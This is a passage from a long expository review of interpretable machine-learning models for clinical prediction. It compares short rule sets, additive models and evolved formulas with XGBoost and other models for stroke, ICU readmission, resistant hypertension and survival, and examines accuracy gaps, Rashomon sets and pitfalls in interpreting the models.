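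The developers concluded that accuracy trades off against readability, but how strongly varies from task to task. Markus, Kors and colleagues (2024) add in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, a summary of their wider research, that the trade-off seemed stronger at high model complexity. A practice would have to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the short rule for its own task, because a ranking of algorithms does not show this. The doctoral thesis *Opening the black box of explainability* (2025) gives the same advice.

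LASSO, a weighted sum with no complicated interactions, beat the short rules in the Dutch study and, by 0.011, in the stroke study. This suggests that the short rules lost accuracy mainly because they used so few variables and reduced each to yes or no, rather than because they lacked the complexity of boosted trees or random forests.

Part of the deficit may also come from the rules' coarse predictions, which can lower AUROC without changing any decision. For a single yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 scores 0.75.

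EXPLORE also lets clinicians set requirements for a rule's content. The developers tried requiring certain variables, such as age and sex or ones specific to each task, and tried including an existing model, CHADS2, to improve on it. A rule might keep the CHADS2 score and add an alternative, such as "CHADS2 of 2 or more OR kidney disease" (an invented example). The developers concluded that both approaches had the potential to produce rules better suited to clinical use.

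This claim is modest because an exhaustive search already finds the best rule on the training data, so forcing in age and sex cannot improve the fit there. Any gain would have to come from better predictions for new patients, where age may be more dependable than a variable that happened to do well in one database, or from doctors being more willing to use the rule. An extended CHADS2 would also need testing outside the Dutch records, for the same reason as the stroke list.

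### Thousands of rules that are nearly as good

The search found many rules that did almost as well as the best one. Such a collection is called a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given kind of model and a small tolerance ε, it contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

EXPLORE's Rashomon sets contained between 1,381 and 20,320 rules, though these counts depend on the tolerance and many of the rules may be close variants. The rules varied widely in how well they generalised, and some sets were more diverse than others. Two rules that each classify 90% of patients correctly can still disagree on up to 20% of patients, so the choice between them can affect individual patients.

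Researchers have developed ways to explore these sets for other kinds of model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents the first complete list of near-optimal small trees for real datasets. The method skips large parts of the search space after proving that they contain no good trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents another way to list them. Ciaperoni and colleagues (2024) studied rule sets in a similar way and found that two measures of fairness varied considerably among those that predicted about equally well.

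The encouraging interpretation is that clinicians can choose among rules. If the best rule depends on a blood test that few practices order, another rule may predict almost as well without it. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* lists similar reasons to consider models other than the best one, including agreement with expert intuition or with a plausible causal hypothesis. A doctor who found a rule like the asthma rule might be able to replace it with a safer one that is nearly as accurate.

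In practice nobody will read all 20,320 rules, which would take about 170 hours at 30 seconds each. Clinicians would have to state their requirements first and let the program filter the rules, as in the experiments with age and sex. They would also need to test the chosen rule on new patients, because some near-optimal rules generalise much worse than others. Choosing a rule for its results on the test patients would make those results look too good.

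A large Rashomon set is also weaker evidence than it may seem for Rudin's view that a simple model is likely to be among the near-best ones. The thousands of rules in EXPLORE's sets were nearly as good as the best short rule, but not necessarily nearly as good as XGBoost, which had a higher AUROC.

### Why a rule is a weak guide to causes

The discouraging interpretation is that we can learn little from any one of these rules about what drives the disease, because many variables in health records carry almost the same information. If 95 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients took metformin, a common diabetes drug, a rule that mentions diabetes and one that mentions metformin would match nearly the same people. The outcomes of the other five could then determine which rule the algorithm selects. A reader who saw only the selected rule might conclude that metformin is dangerous.

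Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*, measured this kind of instability with LASSO. They built more than 450 models, varying the database or the definitions of the medical conditions, and found that the selected variables overlapped poorly. According to the 2024 summary by Markus and colleagues, the signs of the weights were also unstable, so a variable that raised the predicted risk in one model could lower it in another. These results come from regression, but there is little reason to expect a rule limited to five predictors to be more stable, since it has to leave out even more of the variables that carry similar information.

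Letham and colleagues were more optimistic. Their five stroke lists had many conditions in common, and they suggested that the method may be more stable than decision trees, which can change completely when the training data changes slightly. However, any two of the five training sets shared three-quarters of their patients, so agreement between lists from different databases would be much stronger evidence.

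The fact that the printed stroke list omits diabetes is therefore not evidence that diabetes is harmless in atrial fibrillation. Diabetes may have added too little information to be included once the list accounted for earlier strokes, or other conditions may have provided the same information.

Treatments in a rule are even easier to misread. In the master's thesis *Building an Interpretable Machine Learning Classifier for the Prediction of Brain Tumour*, Charlton (2020) applied Bayesian Rule Lists to brain tumour records and found that they predicted survival about as well as opaque models. The first rule of one list gives patients with a meningioma, a usually benign tumour, a 96% chance of surviving more than a year if surgeons removed it. The prediction may be good, but the rule does not show how much the surgery helped, because surgeons choose patients who are fit enough for an operation.

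Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the average of all the sampled lists, which had the highest AUROC in the stroke study, and showing the doctor several individual lists as examples. The doctor would see how much the lists differ, but none of them would be the model that made the prediction. They would be post-hoc explanations, and Rudin, a co-author of the paper, later argued against using such explanations for high-stakes decisions.

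## Readmission to intensive care: five rules against XGBoost

Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a short rule set loses to XGBoost when predicting which patients will have to return to intensive care. Their study from Leiden University Medical Center, *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, compared a trained model of five rules with XGBoost on the same test patients.

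### The decision and the data

Intensive care beds are scarce, so doctors move patients to an ordinary ward as soon as they think it is safe. Some have to return to intensive care. In *The Epidemiology of ICU Readmissions Across Ten Health Systems*, which covers 185,241 American admissions, 20.6% of readmitted patients died in hospital, compared with 2.1% of the others. Of the 64 physicians surveyed for *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 95% agreed that readmission was an important factor in discharge decisions. They were split on whether the decision is complex, with 36% agreeing and 34% disagreeing.

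The Leiden hospital recorded 15,749 intensive care admissions between January 2011 and January 2020. The researchers excluded some of these, including stays under 12 hours, patients who died in intensive care and direct transfers to other hospitals, which left 12,172 admissions. They turned each record into 550 features. For breathing rate, for example, these include the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and number of measurements for the first 24 hours, the last 24 hours and the whole stay. The outcome was a return to intensive or medium care within seven days of discharge. The researchers randomly split the admissions into 9,737 for training and 2,435 for testing.

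The paper gives the readmission rate as 6.71%, or 852 cases, but 852 out of 12,172 is 7.0%. The percentage probably comes from a master's thesis on nearly the same data, *Predicting Intensive Care Unit Readmission* (van der Meijden, 2021), which reports 820 readmissions among 12,189 admissions and gives the same 6.71% in a table of patient characteristics. The error is small, and 7% is the better figure for the 2025 study.

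### Overlapping rules without a hidden order

A rule in a list depends on the rules above it, and rules in a set can depend on each other less visibly. When several rules match, for instance, Lakkaraju and colleagues let the best-performing one decide. Yang and van Leeuwen object in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) that every other rule then has an unstated condition, "unless a higher-ranked rule also applies". Their alternative, TURS (truly unordered rule sets), first appeared in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022). When a patient matches several rules, TURS pools all the training patients who match at least one of those rules and predicts the pool's readmission rate.

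Suppose two rules cover 100 patients each, with 22 readmissions under the first and 20 under the second. Forty patients match both rules, and 9 of them were readmitted. Together, the rules cover 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 patients and 22 + 20 − 9 = 33 readmissions, so a new patient who matches both gets an estimated risk of 33/160, or 20.6%.

Yang and van Leeuwen use the pooled rate rather than the rate among the 40 shared patients (9/40, or 22.5%), partly because overlaps are often small. Two more readmissions among the 40 would raise the overlap rate to 27.5%, but the pooled rate only to 21.9%. A new patient may also match a combination of rules that no training patient matched, leaving no overlap rate to use. Pooling still works in that case, and the risk printed beside each rule remains the observed rate among everyone who matches it.

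If two overlapping rules have very different risks, the pooled rate describes neither group well. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that such overlaps make the predictions fit worse, so training tends to avoid them but can still produce them.

Training adds one rule at a time. It scores a rule set by how many bits it takes to write down the rules and then, with their help, the outcomes of all the training patients. This is the minimum description length principle. With 550 features and 20 candidate cut-offs for each, as in Leiden, a rule with two conditions costs about 39 bits:

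- 9 bits for the number of conditions
- 17 bits for the choice of two features
- just over 6 bits for each cut-off and its direction

In one group of 494 patients, 110 were readmitted. Encoding their outcomes takes about 462 bits using the overall readmission rate of 7%, but 378 bits using the group's own rate of 22%. A rule for this group therefore saves 84 bits, which is more than it takes to encode the rule itself. A rule for a group of 50 patients with the same rate would save only 8 or 9 bits, so the algorithm would reject it. Smaller terms in the formula change these numbers slightly. As with Bayesian Rule Lists, each extra rule must cover enough patients to justify adding it.

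### The five rules

The algorithm learned these rules, and Yang and colleagues added the clinical interpretations. Urea is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and the clotting time comes from a blood test called APTT.

| Rule | Readmission risk | Training patients | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest urea ≥ 12.1 AND median breathing rate in last 24 hours ≥ 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 | Kidney trouble, respiratory failure or both |
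| Longest clotting time ≥ 43.1 AND mean urea ≥ 16.338 | 19.9% | 548 | Clotting and kidney problems, possibly failure of several organs |
| Mean white-cell count in last 24 hours ≥ 20.81 | 16.2% | 464 | Severe inflammation or infection |
| At least 6 potassium measurements in first 24 hours AND no heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 | Unstable patient, or concern about blood salts |
| At least 2 platelet measurements in first 24 hours AND last urea < 9.2 AND heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 | Routine monitoring of a stable patient |
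| None of the above | 5.9% | 3,220 | |

The cut-offs in the first three rules are clearly abnormal values. Across all patients, the median highest urea was 7.5 and the median breathing rate before discharge was 17. Patients in the riskiest group had also stayed longer, a median of 9.6 days compared with 1.1 overall, so an experienced doctor would probably worry about them even without a model. Even in this group, 78% did not return within a week.

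A third of the training patients matched no rule. Their readmission risk of 5.9% is close to the average, so the model provides little information about them, yet they account for more than a quarter of the readmissions.

The group sizes add up to 890 more than the number of training patients, so at most 890 patients matched more than one rule. Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which overlapping rules agreed so closely that picking one at random would have been good enough. Most overlaps here involve risks between 13% and 22%, but a patient with low urea after heart surgery and a very high white-cell count can match both the 1.9% rule and the 16.2% rule. The low-risk group is more than eight times as large as the other, so the pooled risk is only about 3%, less than half the hospital's average. A doctor who read the white-cell rule alone would expect 16%. Determining which figure is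 more accurate would require outcomes for patients with this combination.

Two of the rules count how often staff ran a blood test. Frequent potassium tests probably mean someone was worried about the patient, so the rule partly reflects the judgement of doctors and nurses. The count would mean something else if the hospital made frequent testing routine. This resembles the asthma rule, where the data also mixed illness with the care patients received.

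The white-cell rule attracted the most attention outside the hospital. ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) and Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* both say that patients whose white-cell count rises before discharge return more than three times as often as average. The rule requires a high average count over the last 24 hours, whether or not it is rising, and the 16.2% readmission rate for these patients is about 2.3 times the average. Only the group with high urea and fast breathing has a rate more than three times the average.

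### Accuracy on the test patients

The comparison included four older methods: the rule learners CN2 and RIPPER and the decision-tree learners CART and C4.5.

| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.752 (0.716–0.785) | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.727 (0.685–0.766) | – | – |
| TURS | 0.705 (0.666–0.746) | 5 | 2.0 |
| CART | 0.686 (0.644–0.724) | 27 | 4.2 |
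| CN2 | 0.647 (0.603–0.688) | 846 | 2.5 |
| C4.5 | 0.561 (0.509–0.614) | 250 | 15.9 |
| RIPPER | 0.504 (0.486–0.503) | 2 | 6.0 |

RIPPER's interval does not contain its own estimate, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong, but RIPPER clearly performed close to chance. Some other scores changed before publication. The slides *Explainable Models for Clinical Data Analysis* (van Leeuwen, September 2024) list 0.735 for the random forest and 0.539 for C4.5. The change in C4.5's score is as large as the random forest's final lead over TURS (0.022), so that lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

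XGBoost's lead of 0.047 is more convincing. It means XGBoost correctly ranks about five more of every hundred pairs of patients. The lead is probably real, because each model's score lies just outside the other's interval. An interval for the difference itself would be a better test, since both models ranked the same patients.

Ties explain part of the difference. The rules assign a 5.9% risk to everyone who matches none of them and a 1.9% risk to nearly everyone in the large surgical group. By a rough count from the training figures, these two groups alone produce ties in about one in seven pairs of patients. XGBoost can rank patients within both groups, which would help a hospital that had to choose among them.

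Yang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all alarm thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.07 here. XGBoost scored 0.181 and TURS 0.164, so most alarms from either model would be false.

The five rules did have the advantage that their printed risks held up well in new patients. In a doctoral thesis on the same data, *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, Yang (2024) compared each rule's risk in the training data with the rate among test patients. The average difference was 0.6 percentage points for TURS, 3.1 for CART and 4.1 for CN2. A small difference is expected when groups are large, and it matters if doctors are going to read the numbers.

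### Logistic regression did as well as XGBoost

The 2025 comparison left out logistic regression, but van der Meijden had tested it on nearly the same admissions for a master's thesis. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, had an AUROC of 0.74 on the test patients, the same as XGBoost and a neural network. This suggests that the five rules lost accuracy mainly because they used so few features and reduced each to a cut-off, which also seemed to be the problem with the short rules for stroke and primary care.

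The logistic regression used 416 features, too many for it to be a readable alternative. Van der Meijden asked two intensive care physicians to judge the 20 most influential features of each model. They judged 19 of XGBoost's features relevant and one contrary to clinical practice. They marked eight of the logistic regression's features as irrelevant and seven of the neural network's as contrary to practice. The physicians therefore preferred XGBoost's explanations, although they had some trouble reading the SHAP plots. Two physicians' judgments of 20 features per model are limited evidence for choosing between equally accurate models.

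The three models' predicted risks also needed correcting before use. Van der Meijden gave readmissions extra weight in training because there were few of them, and this inflated the predictions. Only about 30% of the patients to whom XGBoost gave a risk of about 70% were readmitted. Platt scaling, a standard adjustment, largely fixed this.

More seriously, van der Meijden found an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.81 for patients who had had heart or chest surgery, but only 0.60 to 0.62 for everyone else. These surgical patients return less often, and van der Meijden suggests that doctors may need less help with them. Two of the five TURS rules depend on whether the patient had such surgery, so the rules probably have the same weakness. An overall score of 0.70 or 0.75 may therefore overstate how useful either model would be for the harder cases.

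### A physician's objections to two rules

Yang's thesis includes a pilot in which a specialist from the hospital read the rules and objected to two of them. The specialist could not edit a rule directly and could only give feedback in the form "remove this rule because this variable is irrelevant". The algorithm then deleted the rule, kept the other four unchanged and searched for a replacement that did not use the variable.

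The specialist first objected to the number of platelet measurements in the low-risk surgical rule. The algorithm replaced that condition with the number of white-cell measurements and kept the other two. The new rule covered 3,958 patients instead of 3,922, with the same risk of 1.9%, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.706.

Yang presents this as a success, and the method did apply the instruction without losing accuracy. But the new condition still uses a count of blood tests, and both physicians in van der Meijden's study had said that such counts made little clinical sense, except for haemoglobin and blood gases. When one variable is banned, the algorithm can pick a close substitute, so feedback would need to cover whole families of variables, such as all counts of measurements.

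The second objection was to the white-cell rule, which has only one condition. Its replacement assigned a risk of 3.0% to 839 patients who had no recorded value for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, at the end of their stay. The change removed a warning about possible infection and added a rule about a missing test, but AUROC fell by only 0.001. The 2025 paper kept the original white-cell rule, which news reports later singled out.

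The pilot shows that unordered rules are easy to replace one at a time. Like EXPLORE's Rashomon sets, it also confirms that many rule sets can be about equally accurate, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether a replacement is an improvement. One person's comments on two rules can't show whether this process increases doctors' trust, and Yang leaves that question to future user studies.

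### Four hours with an additive model

Clinicians at the University Hospital Münster in Germany inspected a larger model for a similar task, predicting readmission or death within three days of leaving intensive care. The model was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that made the asthma effect visible. The researchers had data from 15,589 stays and limited the model to 85 curves and pairwise terms so that people could inspect them all. Two senior physicians and the model's developer did so in four hours, about three minutes per term.

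The team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18, including all five pairwise terms, whose clinical meaning they could not work out. Five of the removed curves were for a clotting test, because the team noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, which made the curves learned from older data invalid. The second Leiden rule has a cut-off for the same kind of test, so another hospital would have to check that its laboratory measures clotting comparably.

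The model with the remaining 67 curves had an AUROC of 0.680 on patients from the two most recent years, compared with 0.665 for gradient-boosted trees that used all 1,423 features. This difference is well within the variation between repeated runs. The readable model therefore matched boosting in Münster, whereas the AUROC of the five rules in Leiden was 0.047 lower than that of boosting. The Münster model was much larger and kept a full curve for each measurement, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results, though the patients and the outcome also differed.

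The inspection required judgment, because most curves looked at least slightly odd and the team struggled to decide which were bad enough to remove. They also caught themselves inventing medical explanations for curves without clear evidence. Five rules are quicker to read, but the clinical interpretations in the Leiden table carry the same risk, since the researchers wrote them after seeing the rules.

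### Other hospitals and use on the ward

All the Leiden results come from one hospital, whose data were split at random into training and test sets. Both sets include patients from every year, so the test could not show whether the rules would fail after a change in treatment or equipment. Some patients may also have admissions in both sets.

The outcome also counted patients who died on the ward without returning to intensive care as "not readmitted". By the paper's percentages, roughly 500 patients who were not readmitted within a week died within 30 days, compared with 852 readmissions. Yang and colleagues also had no record of which patients had orders against resuscitation or intubation, and some of these patients would not have returned to intensive care however ill they became. A low predicted risk therefore does not always mean that a patient is doing well.

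Experience with a commercial model suggests that using a model at another hospital would affect its predictions. Pacmed Critical is a gradient-boosted model that estimates the risk of readmission or death within seven days. In *Predicting Readmission or Death after Discharge from the ICU*, it had an AUROC of 0.72 at a second academic hospital, and its risks were poorly calibrated. Retraining on local data raised the AUROC to 0.79. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) also warn in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* that locally built models may not work well elsewhere.

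The Leiden rules would at least be easy to check. Yang and colleagues point out that another hospital could find the patients who match a rule and count how many were readmitted to intensive care. With 100 patients in the riskiest group, the hospital could estimate that group's readmission rate to within about eight percentage points. This would test the published risks but not show whether the rules help doctors.

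ICT&Health reported in August 2026 that the Leiden model was not yet in clinical use, and Yang and colleagues had not studied whether clinicians would accept it. Pacmed Critical is further along, as a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals began introducing it in 2023. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a comparison of readmissions, deaths and length of stay in periods with and without the software. A trial of the five rules would need about 9,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in readmissions from 7% to 6% with the usual 80% power, while the Leiden researchers had 12,172 usable admissions from nine years.

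## Hypertension, heart failure and diabetes: formulas and rules found by evolution

The Leiden rules could only compare single measurements with cut-offs, which probably made them somewhat less accurate. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, preferably a short one, that can add, multiply or take logarithms of measurements as well as compare them with cut-offs. Researchers have used it to find patients with treatment-resistant hypertension, and have evolved rule sets in a similar way to recommend treatment for heart failure and diabetes.

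### How a formula evolves

The most common procedure imitates natural selection, as Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*. A program creates a population of random formulas and tests them on the training data. The better ones tend to survive and become parents. Crossover swaps pieces between two parents, mutation changes a piece at random, and a further step may tune the numbers in the formulas. The program repeats this for many generations.

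These six fictitious candidates identify treatment-resistant hypertension. Size counts every variable, number and operator.

| Candidate | Size | Errors per 100, training | Errors per 100, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drugs ≥ 3 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| B: pressure > 140 | 3 | 26 | 25 |
| C: drugs ≥ 3 AND pressure > 130 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| D: drugs ≥ 3 AND age > 60 | 7 | 17 | 18 |
| E: C OR drugs ≥ 5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
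| F: E OR (calcium > 10 AND age < 47) | 19 | 8 | 13 |

Candidate C could descend from A and B. Crossover joins them with AND, and a mutation lowers the cut-off from 140 to 130.

The program discards B because A is the same size and makes fewer training errors, and it discards D because of C. The other four form a Pareto front between accuracy and size, meaning that each is more accurate than every smaller candidate. Someone still has to choose one of them. F makes more errors than E on the validation patients, whom the search did not use, so F's extra conditions probably fit chance patterns. E is the best choice unless the clinic would accept three more errors per hundred for a shorter rule.

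### Resistant hypertension in health records

Primary aldosteronism, a treatable adrenal disorder that doctors often miss, causes high blood pressure in up to about 1% of American adults. Guidelines recommend screening people whose hypertension resists treatment or comes with unexplained low potassium. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find these patients with FEAT, the feature engineering automation tool. FEAT evolves a few features, such as "mean systolic pressure above 128.6", and combines them by logistic regression.

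The study covered 1,200 patients of a large health system, with 899 for training and 300 for testing. Clinicians read the patients' records and decided who had each condition. The models used data from the same records, so they were reproducing an expert judgement rather than forecasting an event. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on the test patients. Ridge regression is a logistic regression that shrinks its weights but keeps every variable.

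| Model | Hypertension | With low potassium | Treatment-resistant | Size of the treatment-resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 67 |
| LASSO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 130 |
| Ridge regression | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 331 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 119,760 |
| FEAT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 11 |

Almost any method could recognise ordinary hypertension. For low potassium, FEAT matched the random forest with a model of size 8. Resistant hypertension was harder, and FEAT did much worse than the random forest. La Cava and colleagues call this a small decrement, citing cross-validation scores of 0.69 and 0.75, but the gap on the test patients was twice as large. FEAT's AUROC was 0.93, against 0.96 for the random forest. The study did not include boosted trees, so how FEAT compares with them is unknown.

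The treatment-resistant model is short enough to print:

```
score = baseline
  + 1.33  if more than 1 visit while prescribed 3 or more
          blood-pressure drugs
  + 0.95  if mean systolic pressure > 128.6 mmHg
  + 0.49  if median of at least 1.25 visits a year while
          prescribed 4 or more of these drugs
  + 0.42  if the notes mention hypertension more than 40 times
  + 0.40  if highest calcium > 10.1 mg/dL
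  - 0.52  x variation (standard deviation) in yearly visits
          while prescribed 2 of these drugs
```

A logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the model flags patients above 0.40. At that threshold, it found 62% of the resistant cases among 200 randomly chosen test patients, down from 82% in training. The researchers assumed that 7.5% of primary-care patients have resistant hypertension, which gives a precision of 0.70. Among 1,000 primary-care patients, the model would flag about 66, of whom about 46 would have resistant hypertension and perhaps nine would have primary aldosteronism.

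Calcium was the surprising variable, because no clinical standard for resistant hypertension mentions it. Patients with the condition had 4.4 times the odds of a raised maximum calcium level, and raised levels were associated with more days on thiazide diuretics, which can increase calcium. Cava Lab's blog post *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* (2023) suggests that high calcium may be a sign that patients take their prescribed pills, which health records rarely show. This is plausible, but the lab thought of it after seeing the model. Another possible explanation is that patients with resistant hypertension probably have more blood tests, and the highest of many measurements tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

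Because the FEAT model was small, it wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or kidney disease. The larger LASSO model lowered these patients' scores because of high creatinine or a heart-failure diagnosis. Larger models that FEAT found had terms similar to LASSO's, but they did worse on the validation patients. The training set had only 103 patients with resistant hypertension, and La Cava and colleagues think more cases might have changed that result.

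The same paper tested FEAT on 25 diagnosis tasks, using intensive care data with 35,621 patients in the training set. With at most ten features, FEAT had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for logistic regression of the same size and 0.77 for a neural network. With up to 100 features, FEAT's average AUROC rose only to 0.74, and few people could understand a formula that long.

### Evolved treatment rules for heart failure and diabetes

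EVOTER evolves rule sets instead of formulas. The rules' conditions can compare two variables, multiply them by coefficients and refer to earlier measurements. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) used EVOTER to recommend treatments and compared it with neural networks evolved for the same purpose. They could not try thousands of treatment policies on patients, so they trained a separate model on past records to predict outcomes and scored each policy by the outcomes the model predicted.

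In the heart-failure test, the best rule sets had an average predicted death rate of 10.8% and the best networks 10.7%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.76). The random forest that made these predictions was not very accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with real patients' outcomes, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two "interventions" were ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and serum creatinine, a kidney test. These are measurements, not treatments a doctor can prescribe. The result shows that rules can express a policy about as well as a small network can, but it is not evidence that either would prevent deaths.

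One of these rule sets had 47 rules. Eighteen never applied to any patient in the data, and removing them left 29, of which about four were active for each patient. The set is still far longer than the lists for stroke or readmission, but following a single recommendation requires reading only the active rules.

The diabetes test used records from 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The policies chose among 21 drug treatments to avoid readmission and get patients home. In the records, 78% of patients went home and 60% were not readmitted. The predictor put both figures at 99% under the best rule set, which no choice of diabetes drug is likely to achieve. A search through many policies tends to find those that score well because of the predictor's mistakes, and the predictor learned from patients whose doctors had chosen drugs partly by how ill they were.

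Neural networks did somewhat better than rules here on both readmission (p = 0.0012) and discharge (p = 0.03). Shahrzad and colleagues call the difference barely significant because the confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, and the readmission p-value is far from borderline.

The best diabetes rule set had only seven rules. A medical expert removed redundant conditions and translated the rest into plain English. This is the sixth:

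```
IF age 30 to 60 AND musculoskeletal diagnosis AND not Asian
   AND not sent by a court AND admitted as an emergency
THEN insulin
```

Shahrzad and colleagues use this rule to show that readable models can reveal bias. They consider race medically relevant in this case, but point out that a similar condition elsewhere could come from unrepresentative data, and that a person could then delete it. The condition is easier to spot in this rule than in a network's weights. But scoring the rule on predicted outcomes cannot establish whether Asian patients should get a different drug.

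The expert judged the whole set to be a meaningful treatment policy, but its fifth rule prescribes tolazamide, a tablet for adults with type 2 diabetes, to patients whose admission type is "newborn". Because the database covers diabetic inpatients, these entries may well be clerical errors, but a careful reader should still have objected to the rule. One person's approval is therefore weak protection against bad rules, even when they are written in plain English.

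EVOTER also used blood-pressure recordings from about 4,000 intensive care patients to predict dangerous drops in the next 30 minutes. It caught 96% of these drops, with a false-positive rate of 39%.

### Evolved formulas against boosted trees

*Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (Rovito and Virgolin, 2025) includes a comparison with boosted trees, which the hypertension study lacks. Rovito and Virgolin evolved formulas for the time until death, relapse or another event on five medical datasets, with 50 random splits of each. The scores below are median concordance indices on the test data. The concordance index, the counterpart of AUROC for event times, is the share of comparable pairs of people that a model puts in the right order. Cox regression is the standard weighted sum for such data.

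| Dataset | Formula, 3 variables | Largest formula | Largest Cox model | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Seriously ill inpatients | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| Framingham cohort | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Breast cancer | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.671 |
| Breast cancer relapse | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.621 |

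With only three variables, the formulas came within 0.002 of boosting on three datasets, but trailed it by 0.018 on the Framingham data and 0.026 on liver disease. Larger formulas closed the Framingham gap and nearly half of the liver disease gap, but did slightly worse on the other datasets, a sign of overfitting.

Large Cox models matched or beat boosting on three of the five datasets, so the data probably had little complexity for any method to exploit. The evolved formulas' advantage was that they did nearly as well with few variables. On breast cancer, the formula scored 0.668 and a three-variable Cox model scored 0.634.

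Boosting, like evolution, can produce compact models. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses it to build short risk scores, including one for hospital admission with heart failure. XGBoost was significantly better than these scores at predicting continuous quantities, but about equal for yes-or-no outcomes and event times.

Ferguson and colleagues summarise two other recent applications. Arina, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality prediction after major surgery in a mixed population through machine learning*, evolved a model of death within a year of surgery that outperformed regression and tree-based models. A study of bloodstream infections in intensive care produced formulas, most with three to six variables, that also beat most competing models. But every competing model except the decision trees had a specificity of zero, meaning it flagged every patient without the condition.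 Those models needed a different threshold, so they are a poor comparison. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the value of symbolic regression over other methods "remains unproven".

### When a short formula is hard to read

Rovito and Virgolin print this formula for the seriously ill inpatients, where the result is the logarithm of a patient's relative risk at any moment:

0.176 log|x₁| + 0.06 log|3.428x₂₇ + 2.681x₄₁| − 0.053 log|log|x₂₇| + 0.268| − 1.195

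The formula has three variables and fits on one line, but the logarithm inside another logarithm makes the third term spike when x₂₇ is near 0.765. The term adds 0.13 when x₂₇ is 0.70, 0.48 when it is 0.765 and 0.16 when it is 0.80. A patient at 0.765 therefore gets a predicted risk about 40% higher than a similar patient at 0.70 or 0.80, because the inner expression happens to pass through zero there. Hardly anyone would notice this from the formula, but a plot of the term at fine intervals would show it. The researchers acknowledge that the logarithms, which they modified to avoid numerical errors, probably make interpretation harder.

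Another problem is that programs often convert each variable to standard deviations from its mean before the search, so doctors can't easily interpret a blood pressure cut-off of −0.8 until it is converted back to mmHg. If the training patients had a mean of 78 mmHg and a standard deviation of 16 (invented figures), the cut-off would be 78 − 0.8 × 16 = 65.2 mmHg. *Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators* (Deng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) builds this conversion into its method and compares 13 learned cut-offs with clinical guidelines. Four were within 10% of the guideline value and seven within 20%. A mismatch gives clinicians a specific cut-off to question, but it doesn't prove the model wrong, because a guideline may mark the point at which to start treatment rather than the point where risk rises.

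Rescaling also allows comparisons that make no physical sense. For example, one EVOTER heart-failure rule compares a patient's age with 0.97 times the platelet count. In *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such comparisons made evolved rules for scheduling clinic appointments hard to interpret and trust. They developed a method that repairs rules with inconsistent units.

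A formula can look sensible and still contain a mistake. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) tests Brush, a newer method with if-else branches, by asking it to rediscover two known triage scores from 10,000 emergency records. Brush came close, although ordinary decision trees classified patients slightly better. One printed formula correctly starts with a fast breathing rate, but its last branch uses −189.94 divided by oxygen saturation, a term that is not in the original score. That branch predicts a risk of about 12% at a saturation of 95% and 9% at 80%, so a dangerous fall in oxygen slightly lowers the predicted risk. The paper suggests the term may be an artefact. The researchers could identify the error because they already knew the correct score, which they would not for a new disease.

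### Different runs, different formulas

Evolution starts from random formulas and makes random changes, so a second run on the same patients may end with a different formula. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the results can depend heavily on the random starting point, and that small changes in the training data can produce very different solutions. Two formulas may also look different but be mathematically equivalent, which makes it harder to tell whether two runs found different solutions.

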